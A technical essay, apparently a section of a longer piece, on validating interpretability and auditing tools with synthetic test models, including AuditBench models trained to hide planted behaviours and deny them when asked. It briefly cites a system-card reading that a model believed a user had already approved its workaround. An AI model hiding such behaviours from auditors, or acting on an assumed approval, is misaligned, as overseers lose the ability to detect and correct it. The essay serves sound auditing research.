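Validating an interpretability tool therefore starts with writing down the claim to be tested. The claim should name the tool, the property it is supposed to detect, the kind of model, and the decision that depends on the result. "Activation oracles reveal hidden goals" is too vague to test. A testable version might be: "If a chat model of about 70 billion parameters secretly favours one country's interests, an auditor with this activation oracle will find out at least nine times in ten, and the developer will release the model if the auditor finds nothing." A tester can work out from this claim what to plant, in what kind of model, and which score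 counts as a failure. The required score depends on the decision. If a clean result only moved the model down a queue for closer inspection, five times in ten might be enough.

### The lower-bound argument

A test is necessary for a claim if every tool that satisfies the claim would pass it, so a failure refutes the claim. A test is sufficient if every tool that passes it satisfies the claim, so a pass establishes the claim. Reading a number plate from 20 metres is a necessary test for drivers but not a sufficient one. Someone who can't do it shouldn't drive, but many people who can do it have never learned to drive.

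Researchers who build test models usually claim only that passing their tests is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call their benchmark for SAEs a "controlled lower-bound test". Its artificial activations are sums of known directions, so the assumption behind SAEs is true by construction. They argue that an SAE design that fails even there is unlikely to work on a real language model.

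The argument predates SAEs, and one of its most thorough versions concerns saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's prediction. Testers used to check whether the highlighting fell on the object a person would expect. But a model might recognise a baseball bat from the batter and the glove, in which case correct highlighting would leave out the bat. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) avoided this problem in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* by building models whose reasoning they controlled.

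Their images were black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a 10-pixel box and a 4-pixel box. These objects can appear in 12 combinations, and the label on each combination determines what a network has to learn. If only the three combinations with both boxes are labeled 1, the network must look for both boxes and ignore the letter. The researchers trained networks on seven such rules and checked on new images that the networks followed them. Two rules depended on a single object and five on several. In one of the five, the answer depends on the large box when the small box is present and on the letter otherwise.

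Kim and colleagues then ran ten leading saliency methods. They counted a map as a success if more than half of its total weight fell on the objects that mattered. With the single-object rules, six of the ten methods met this threshold on average. Scores dropped as more objects appeared in the image, even when the extra objects had no effect on the answer. With the other five rules, average scores were mostly below one half. The maps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores fell further, even with the single-object rules.

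They concluded that their scores are roughly an "optimistic upper bound" on performance in complicated real settings. Kim and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that methods that fail these tasks will therefore be less effective on real ones.

### What the argument assumes

Write q(test) for a tool's score on the test models and q(real) for its score on naturally trained ones. A failure shows that q(test) is below the pass mark. It follows that q(real) is below the mark too, but only if

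q(real) ≤ q(test).

This assumption is safe when the test is at least as easy as the real case in every respect that matters to the tool. If the test is easier in some respects and harder in others, the inequality could hold in either direction. The stadium photographs support the assumption for visual clutter, since adding clutter made the scores worse.

People can easily misjudge which differences make a case easier. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped exactly one game. These transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game, though a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from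 the result that part of the chip is dedicated to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording argue that methods that fail to explain a chip are unlikely to explain a brain, because the chip is smaller, has no randomness and contains one type of transistor, whereas a brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

The last of these differences could have the opposite effect. One method Jonas and Kording discuss sorts components into types by their wiring, and it reported several types among transistors that are physically all alike. In a brain, where cells do differ in kind, the method would have real types to find. Jonas and Kording advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some of the audience loved it and others objected that he was taking the analogy much too far, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study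 the brain*.

### How a good tool can fail an easy test

The assumption is weakest for tools trained on real cases. These tools rely on regularities in their training data, which an artificial case may lack even if it looks simple to a person.

*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) tested a reconstruction method trained on CT slices, without retuning, on 20 artificial images of ellipses, rectangles and stripes. It compared the method with total variation, a hand-written penalty that favours flat patches with sharp edges. The learned method detected lesions significantly better than total variation in three of six conditions on CT images, but in only one on the artificial images. A tester with only the artificial images would have seen little reason to prefer the learned method. However, the evidence for a real drop is thin, because the change between the two kinds of image was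 significant in just one condition. Flat shapes are also ideal for total variation, so the learned method may have lost its lead partly because total variation improved.

A learned tool can work well on material unlike its training data. *External phantom-based validation of a deep-learning network* describes a network for improving PET scans, which map a radioactive tracer in the body. The researchers trained it on patient scans and got good results on phantoms, which they regard as the more unusual case for the network. Researchers have to test a learned tool on a simple artificial object to find out whether it works there.

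The same doubt applies to interpretability tools. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by randomly generated rules. A model might decide whether to buy a car from ten listed facts, of which only two affect the answer. An AI agent saw ten of the model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, then wrote down its guess at the rule and predicted further decisions. For models that had no training in explaining themselves, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without a tool. The best tool, which traces how much each input contributed to the output, raised this to 79.7%. With SAE features it was 74.9%, and the logit lens and circuit tracing did not help either. Zhong and colleagues conclude that tools that perform poorly in such a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit, which is harder.

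Pando may be a less favourable test for SAEs than it looks. The SAEs came ready-made from GemmaScope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, and their features reflect concepts those models already had. A model would not learn a random rule about the colour and age of cars from ordinary text, so there is no reason to expect a feature for it. There might well be a feature for a tendency to manipulate people, as Anthropic's "strategic manipulation" feature suggests. An SAE could therefore fail on Pando and still be of some use in an audit.

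Zhong and colleagues investigated why the tools failed, which makes their result more informative than the scores alone. On the car-buying models, they tested whether each tool's output could separate the facts that affected the decision from those that didn't. The gradient-based tools reached an AUROC above 0.79, while the SAE features were at chance, about 0.50. So the activations and weights contained the relevant information, but the SAE features didn't capture it. It is still unknown whether SAE features would also fail to capture a tendency that arose in ordinary training.

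A test can also be unfair for reasons unrelated to training. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed what looks like a minimum requirement for saliency methods. If a method produces the same map after the trained network is replaced with one that has random weights, it can't be explaining the trained network. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed this test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that one of the test sets consisted of handwritten digits on an empty background. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit because the rest of the image is empty. The two maps can then match even if the method is sound.

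Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted both halves for the random network and the espresso half for the trained one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that a failure on this check reflects a particular combination of method, model and task, and doesn't show that the method ignores the model in general.

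### When a failure does count

Before a low score can count as a tool's failure, a test must show that the correct answers could be found. In SynthSAEBench, the best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, where F1 combines missed and false activations into a single score and 1 is perfect. Linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.974, which shows that the answers were there to find.

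But the benchmark may be harder than a real model in some respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each SAE only 4,096 features to represent 16,384 true ones. They defend this by arguing that SAEs for real language models always have fewer features than the model does. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that they had to guess such settings. If they packed the features more tightly than real models do, a good SAE could do badly on the benchmark and well in practice. Their best reply is that several known strengths and weaknesses of different SAE designs on real language models reappear on the benchmark, which would be surprising if the artificial activations were hard in some unrealistic way.

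A failure is also more informative when its cause is known and is found in real cases too, as with tractography's false connections, which arise from shared passages that real brains also have. The equivalent for an interpretability tool would be to trace its failure to a specific obstacle, such as features that usually occur together, and show that naturally trained models contain it. A failure refutes only the claim under test. An SAE with an F1 of 0.88 does not recover features perfectly, but it may be good enough to pick out transcripts for a person to read.

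### Why a pass is not enough

The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the random-weights check in 2018. But it was also one of the four methods that fell short on the simplest rules in Kim and colleagues' simulations. Yona and Greenfeld concede that the check, when done fairly, may be too weak to tell saliency methods apart.

A harder test doesn't remove the difficulty. In the simulations, several methods did well when one object determined the answer and badly when several did. To know which result applies to a new model, a user would have to know how complicated the model's reasoning is, which is what they wanted the method to reveal.

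Test models for safety audits may also be too easy to read. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of activation oracles, steering and the logit lens depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the test models, and that more realistic training often made the models harder to read. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that tools that helped with one kind of test model often made results worse on another. Test results also depend on the choice of score. *Patient-derived PixelPrint phantoms for evaluating clinical imaging performance* (Im, Halliburton and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a printed lung phantom, noise and CNR alone supported dose cuts of up to 96%, but scores that also compared the structure of the images supported cuts of at most 83%.

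### What one result is worth

Suppose a tool has passed its tests with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9. An auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour runs the tool and finds nothing. How likely should the auditor now think it is that the model has the behaviour?

Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 100 have the behaviour. The tool misses 10 of those and correctly clears 810 of the other 900. That makes 820 clean results, 10 of them wrong, so the chance that the model has the behaviour has fallen from 10% to about 1.2%. In general, with prior probability p, sensitivity s and specificity c,

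P(behaviour | clean result) = (1 − s)p / [(1 − s)p + c(1 − p)].

Suppose that the sensitivity of 0.9 holds only for test models, and that on naturally trained models it is 0.3. The tool then misses 70 of the 100, and 70 of 880 clean results are wrong, so a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. The auditor cannot tell from the audit which sensitivity is right. A large drop is quite possible. In the Berlin experiment, detection of faint lesions fell by more than half from the acrylic neck to the printed one.

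If only 2% of audited models have the behaviour, then 20 in 1,000 do, and the tool flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of the 116 flags, or about 15.5%, are right. A developer who held back every flagged model would be holding back a harmless one more than five times out of six. When a behaviour is rare, the reliability of a flag depends far more on false alarms than on misses. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%, while raising the specificity to 0.99 would raise it to about 65%.

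A second tool can help confirm a flag, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The tractography groups often agreed on bundles that did not exist, and two tools that read the same activations could mislead an auditor in the same way.

The 10% and 2% are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often released models have hidden behaviours, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with several priors and see whether the decision changes.

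### How many cases a test really contains

Sensitivity is itself an estimate from a limited number of cases. Suppose a tool finds the planted behaviour every time. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual upper bound, with 95% confidence, is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

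AuditBench contains 56 models, so a perfect record there seems to limit the miss rate to about 5%. (None of the 13 tool set-ups that Sheshadri and colleagues tried came close to a perfect record.) But the 56 models are variants of only 14 behaviours. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and combined each of these with two kinds of training against confessing it. If a tool is good at detecting flattery, it will probably detect it in several of the variants, so four successes are weaker evidence than four different behaviours would be. They also used six of the behaviours to develop their tools, and success on those partly reflects the tuning. The bound depends heavily on what counts as a separate case:

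| What counts as one independent case | Number of cases | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each run of the auditing agent, 16 per model | 896 | 0.3% |
| Each model | 56 | 5% |
| Each behaviour | 14 | 19% |
| Each behaviour not used to develop the tools | 8 | 31% |
| Each combination of training methods | 4 | 53% |

Which row applies depends on the claim. Repeated runs show how consistent the agent is on these models, but give no evidence about others. For a claim about behaviours that nobody has tried yet, the number of cases is closer to 14 than to 56, or closer to 8 if the tester tuned the tool on the other six. For a claim about models trained in some new way, there are only four cases. To bring the bound below 1%, a tester would need 299 independent cases without a miss. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, with blanks in place of planted behaviours.

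Even then, the bound covers only cases like those in the test. Researchers chose the 14 behaviours and the training methods, so these are not a random sample of what might go wrong in a naturally trained model.

Some test models may show their planted behaviour too weakly to count as tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept only the seven that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. A tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may have missed very little. The paper's own method for uncovering hidden behaviours worked on all seven, which is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%.

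## Building test models with known internal structure

Test models, like phantoms, range from very simple to fairly realistic, and the more realistic ones are harder to know completely. In order of increasing complexity, a tester can generate artificial activations without a model, compile a program into a network's weights, train a network to follow a chosen circuit, or train a new behaviour into an existing language model.

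Instead of building test models, researchers have also tested tools against circuits that people had worked out by hand in ordinary models. The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and is used to name the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, checked this circuit on 10,000 sentences and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some of those inside it, so a tool that gave a different result from the hand-derived circuit might well be right.

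### Artificial activations

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark for SAEs, has no language model in it at all. Its generator produces lists of 768 numbers that stand in for the activations at one point in a model:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b.

Each d is a feature, a fixed direction of length 1. Each c is the strength of that feature in this sample, and b is a constant offset. On average, only 34 of the 16,384 features are active at once, and the rest have a c of zero. A 768-dimensional space can't hold 16,384 directions at right angles to one another, so the features overlap, which reproduces superposition. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with roughly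 2,000 dimensions. Overlap grows very slowly with the number of features, so a fairly small benchmark can match the overlap in a much larger model.

The generator first draws a random number from a bell curve for each feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold. The most common feature should be active in 40% of samples, so its threshold is 0.25. The rarest should be active once in 2,000 samples, so its threshold is 3.29. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to appear together. The generator then draws a strength for each active feature, usually around 4 or 5.

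Finally, it applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which are arranged in 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, a "golden retriever" feature could be active only if "dog" was, and "dog" only if "animal" was. Only one child of each parent can be active at a time, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's.

The tester therefore knows every direction and exactly which features are active in every sample, and can measure whether an SAE's directions match the true ones and whether each SAE feature activates when it should. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million samples each, which takes 15 to 20 minutes per SAE on one high-end chip. Matryoshka SAEs, whose training encourages them to learn general features before specific ones, generally recovered the features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching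 pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs got even better at reconstruction and worse at finding features, evidently because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

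Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite these results, among others, as matching real language models. There, too, Matryoshka SAEs have good features and poor reconstructions, and matching pursuit SAEs have the reverse. Two other popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, are nearly tied in both settings. The gap between SAEs and probes also appears on language models, where allowing more features to be active at once likewise catches more true cases but produces more false positives. The overall ranking of the designs also held when the researchers varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy.

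This is decent evidence that the benchmark ranks SAE designs much as tests on real models would. It is weaker evidence about the size of the scores because of the guessed settings. The real-model results were also known before the benchmark was built, so the agreement is not a blind prediction. The finding about accidental overlaps is new, so checking it on real models would be a fairer test.

Artificial activations are suited to testing SAEs and probes but few other tools. They come without text, so a tester can't check feature labels or an activation oracle's answers. They also come without later layers or an output, which rules out testing steering and circuit discovery. The generator also represents every concept as a straight direction, but researchers have found concepts in language models that appear to be circular.

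### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer, the type of network used for language models. In each transformer layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The programs are written in RASP, a language with one kind of instruction for attention heads and another for MLPs.

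One example computes, at each point in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. For each position, it then selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks. For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of which instruction depends on which.
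2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It turns each instruction into an MLP, which can work as a lookup table, or an attention head.
4. It assigns these components to layers, so that each runs after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own place in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weights.

No training takes place. In the example, the residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running fraction.

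The tester knows what each component does and where each variable is. A circuit discovery tool should find one MLP and one attention head in this model. A probe for the running fraction should not work reliably before the attention step, because until then no token carries information about the others. But a probe for the mark will work from the start, before the model has computed it, because the token's identity is already in the input. A tester can use such cases to see how easily a successful probe could mislead someone about where a computation happens.

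*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small hand-built networks to test attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as one input cancelling the effect of another, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. Lee and colleagues argue that artificial data provide trustworthy ground truth only if the network is also hand-built, because a trained network may get the right answers in a way the data's designer did not intend. They also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods.

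Compiled models provide this certainty, but they look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and nothing is in superposition, so a person can read a variable by looking at the right number. Lindner and colleagues warn that a tool might exploit this, and advise treating results on compiled models as a "minimum bar". RASP programs also give one definite answer, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens. The researchers doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

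"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. It trained a single matrix to do this, with penalties for changing the final output or any layer's output. The model that computes a running fraction still worked with 6 numbers per token instead of 14. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original compiled model stores each token's target position as a set of on/off values, one for each possible position, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. The compressed model still sorts correctly, but the compiled program no longer accurately describes how it does so.

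### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by training the network on what should happen when someone interferes with it. They start with a compiled circuit and a new transformer that has more attention heads than the circuit needs. They assign each component of the circuit to a component in the same layer of the new network and leave the rest of the new network's components unassigned. In the running-fraction network, an MLP in the first layer must do the marking and one head in the second layer must do the averaging. The other heads should not affect the answer.

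Training then cycles through three exercises:

1. **Swap an assigned component.** Take two inputs, such as "x a c x" and "a x a a". Run the second and record the activations of the marking component. Then run the first with the recorded activations in place of its own. The compiled circuit, treated in the same way, now averages the wrong marks and gives 1/4 at the last token instead of 1/2. Adjust the new network's weights so that it also gives 1/4.
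2. **Swap an unassigned component.** The answer should still be 1/2. If it isn't, adjust the weights.
3. **Leave everything alone.** Adjust the weights towards the correct answer.

An earlier method used only the first and third exercises. It never touched the unassigned components, so they could take over part of the calculation, and Gupta and colleagues found that they often did. The researchers added the second exercise and trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of swap on every example in a validation set.

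InterpBench now contains 86 networks. One follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit and the rest follow compiled programs. In the example the researchers plot, the weights are distributed much like those of a network trained normally on the same task.

These networks are made for testing circuit discovery, but they can also be used to test explanations of what the components do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled the roles of 163 components in 84 of the networks, using the original programs as a guide. They then asked AI agents to work out the roles by experiment. The best agent put 79% of the components in the right broad category. On a famous circuit, such as one in GPT-2, an agent might score well by remembering published research instead of experimenting.

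The answer key still has flaws. Training only stops the unassigned components from changing the answer when their activations change. They can still add a constant amount, and the rest of the network may come to rely on it. Swapping activations leaves this constant in place, but zeroing the component's output removes it. In one of the 16 main networks, zeroing a typical unassigned component changed 75% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable. Either way, a circuit discovery tool that works by zeroing would flag components that the key lists as irrelevant, and the tester would score it lower.

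These networks may also be an unfair test because their gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small internal changes, are very small. The researchers suspect that the small gradients come from training to a perfect score and explain why some gradient-based tools did badly. The networks are also tiny: each performs one task, and the circuits that Khan and colleagues used have fewer than two components on average. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on them because there are too few features to find.

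### Behaviours planted in a language model

Nobody knows how to write a RASP program for flattery or secret loyalty, so researchers plant such tendencies by training a working language model further. Sheshadri and colleagues used both of the usual ways to do this for AuditBench. They started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and trained it to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

One way to give a test model a chosen behaviour is to train it on example conversations. The researchers told a Claude model to act as PRISM-4 with that behaviour, and used an automated process to draw out clear demonstrations. They then trained Llama on 3,000 of these conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones so that it would behave normally the rest of the time.

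The other way is to train the model on documents that describe the behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The documents were not conversations for the model to imitate, but when the researchers later told the model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

Models trained in either way often confessed when asked directly, which would make an audit too easy. So the researchers used an automated process to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the replies without the revealing parts, and trained on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. This stage included some conversations that demonstrate the planted behaviour, so the finished document-trained models had also been trained on demonstrations.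 Comparing the two groups therefore does not isolate the difference between training on documents and training on conversations.

Almost any interpretability tool can be used on a test model of this kind, because the model produces ordinary text, has a full set of activations, and can be diffed against the original model. The tester knows what the training data contained and can measure how the model behaves.

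### Known behaviour and known mechanism

The tester does not know how the model produces the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues, for example, trained small models to favour Italian dishes whenever the conversation turns to food. The training may have made words like "risotto" more likely in any text about food, or the model may represent something like a preference for Italy, which affects its choice of dish. Either mechanism would fit the training data, and the researchers did not choose which one the model learned. In the sorting example, the compressed model departed from its program even though the researchers penalised differences at every layer. Training on conversations or documents does not directly constrain the layers.

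Suppose an activation oracle reports that a model prefers Italian food. A tester who planted that preference can mark the report correct. If the oracle adds that the model first considers a French dish and then rejects it, the tester has no known answer to check this claim against. The same problem applies to an SAE feature or a circuit offered as the explanation. A high score on planted behaviours is therefore evidence that a tool helps people find such behaviours, but not that its account of the computation is right.

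Some readings in Anthropic's system cards are claims of this second kind, such as the claim that Claude Opus 5 believed the user had already approved its workaround. Testing such a claim properly would need a model in which the tester knows how a belief is stored and used. So far, the models with known mechanisms do tasks like counting and sorting.

The answer key also covers only the planted behaviour. The extra training may have had side effects, so anything else a tool reports could be a false alarm or a real discovery. Sheshadri and colleagues separately checked their models for unintended behaviours.

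### Checking the test model first

Before using a test model to judge a tool, a tester should check that the model contains the planted structure and uses it. For a circuit, the tester can swap each component's activations and count how often the answer changes. In the 16 main InterpBench networks, swapping a component not assigned to the circuit almost never changed the answer, and the largest effect was a change in 9% of answers. In 11 of the networks, swapping any assigned component changed practically every answer. But in one network, swapping one of the assigned components had practically no effect. A circuit discovery tool that left out this component would be marked wrong, even though leaving it out may be correct.

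For a planted behaviour, the equivalent measure is the quirk expression rate, the share of responses to relevant prompts in which the test model shows its planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues measured it with 435 prompts on the relevant topic, one response to each, and another AI model as the judge. They had first compared the judge with 500 labelled examples and found near-perfect agreement. They also measured the rate in the original model, since any model will sometimes bring up submarines when asked about the military. Their results for models based on OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, were:

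| Planted behaviour | Original model | Test models | Test models, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking cakes | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% | 0–0.3% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Mentioning submarines in military contexts | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% | 0–0.4% |

The ranges cover different training methods, except that the last row leaves out models trained on documents.

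A tool's failure is harder to interpret when the test model rarely shows the behaviour. If a model shows its preference for Italian food in 12% of relevant responses, an auditor who asks ten questions about food has a 28% chance of seeing no sign of it. The original model, at 3%, has a 26% chance of showing at least one apparent sign over the same ten questions. The rate also matters when a tester compares training methods, because a behaviour may be easier to find only when it appears more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until nearly all versions of each model were within 6 percentage points of a reference version.

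The researchers also checked for leakage, where the behaviour turns up in contexts where it shouldn't. If a model mentions submarines in conversations about gardening, a tool can find the behaviour without working out what triggers it. The last column of the table gives the leakage rate on 1,000 general prompts, excluding any on the relevant topic. The researchers also tried instructing an ordinary model to show the behaviour, without training it. Models instructed this way leaked in up to 12.5% of unrelated responses, and the researchers left them out of their main results.

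The tester should also find out whether the behaviour can be discovered without the tool. Szablewski and colleagues showed an AI investigator samples of each model's ordinary output without telling it what they had planted. It did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers excluded them. But the check used prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and an auditor who thought to ask about navies would soon notice the submarines in any of these models. Passing the check therefore shows only that the behaviour is hard to detect in unrelated conversation, not that it is well hidden.

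Some AuditBench behaviours are easy to find through ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an AI agent with no special tools identified the Animal Welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. An interpretability tool could add at most four successes in 64 runs, so testing a tool on these models can show whether it hinders the agent but little about whether it helps.

Before running the tool, a tester should set the limits for all these checks and decide which test models to exclude. Otherwise, if the tool fails on a model, the tester can too easily decide that the planted behaviour was too weak to count.

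## Checking the score and testing where there is nothing to find

A sound test model is of little use if the tester scores the tool's answers badly. In CT, denoising programs raised the contrast-to-noise ratio without helping radiologists find more tumours. Interpretability researchers rely on similarly indirect scores because an ordinary language model has no answer key. A tester can check such a score by applying it to answers already known to be good or bad. The tester can also run the tool on a blank, a case with nothing to find, to see whether it still reports something.

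### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong features

The most basic score for an SAE is how well it rebuilds the activations. Suppose that activations consist of only two numbers, and that an SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (5, 4) exactly in two ways:

2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)

5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) + 0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)

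Both answers have zero error and use two features. But if the third direction stands for deception, deception is strongly active in one answer and absent from the other. Some SAEs also penalise the sum of the weights, which is 7 in the first line and 9 in the second. That penalty favours the first answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model used the smaller sum.

An SAE trains on millions of activations, and the pattern across them could reveal the true directions. If the third feature were real, for example, many activations might lie exactly along (0.6, 0.8). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find the true directions in practice. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of features and the right number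 to use at once. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

Explained variance is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the mean and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly. Recovery was measured by finding the SAE direction closest to each true feature, and a cosine similarity above 0.8 counted as a good match.

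In the more realistic version of the test, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK, which uses a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 out of 3,200.

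The feature frequencies help explain the gap. In the realistic version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE that has learned only these features can reconstruct a good part of most activations, and it can approximate the rest with directions that match no true feature.

### Trying the scores on a perfect SAE

Other scores depend on what someone can do with an SAE's features. SAEBench, the standard collection of these, includes sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from only a few features. It also includes spurious correlation removal (SCR), which starts with a probe that has learned a bias. The probe might predict a person's profession partly from gender, because all the doctors in its training examples were men. The tester switches off the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the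 bias disappears. A related score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), tests whether switching off the features for one concept harms the probe for that concept more than it harms the probes for similar concepts.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked these scores on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. The audit covered 35 trained SAEs, made from five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and four SAEs built to be obviously bad or good. Two of these had random weights, and one had its directions shuffled, so that each feature became active at the right times but pointed the wrong way. The last was a perfect oracle, whose directions and activations were the true ones. Chanin measured true recovery by pairing each SAE direction with a different true direction and averaging the cosine similarities. The table shows how well each score's ranking of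 the trained SAEs agreed with this measure, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order:

| Score | Rank correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, using 16 SAE features | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features, using 16 | 0.87 |
| SCR, switching off 10 SAE features | 0.65 |
| SCR, switching off 500 | −0.64 |
| TPP, switching off 10 | −0.03 |
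| TPP, switching off 500 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing did best overall. On SCR at its usual setting of 10 features, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle needs only one feature for a simple concept, so switching off ten also removes features that were doing something else. The correlation among the imperfect SAEs looks respectable and doesn't reveal this problem, so a tester needs to include a perfect answer in the comparison as well as several mediocre ones.

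Sparse probing cannot identify the best SAE when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. In the single-feature tests with 16 SAE features, accuracy was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, while true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also followed SAEs for a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, through their training. With 500 features switched off, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, which would suggest that an untrained SAE is better. Separately, Chanin trained four close variants of one design three times each. The variants differed by reliably more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is thus among the most precise scores, even though a good reconstruction score is only weak evidence that the features are right.

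### Why the two synthetic tests look so different

Korznikov's team reports recovery below 10% for three designs, while the trained SAEs in Chanin's audit have an average match of 0.56 to 0.79. Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts. Chanin's SAEs had 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, and the average covers only the 4,096 pairs, so the other 12,288 true features do not lower it. In Korznikov's test, the SAE had as many features as there were true ones, and every missed feature counted. That test also did not count pairs below 0.8 as good matches, and an average match of 0.7 can include many such pairs.

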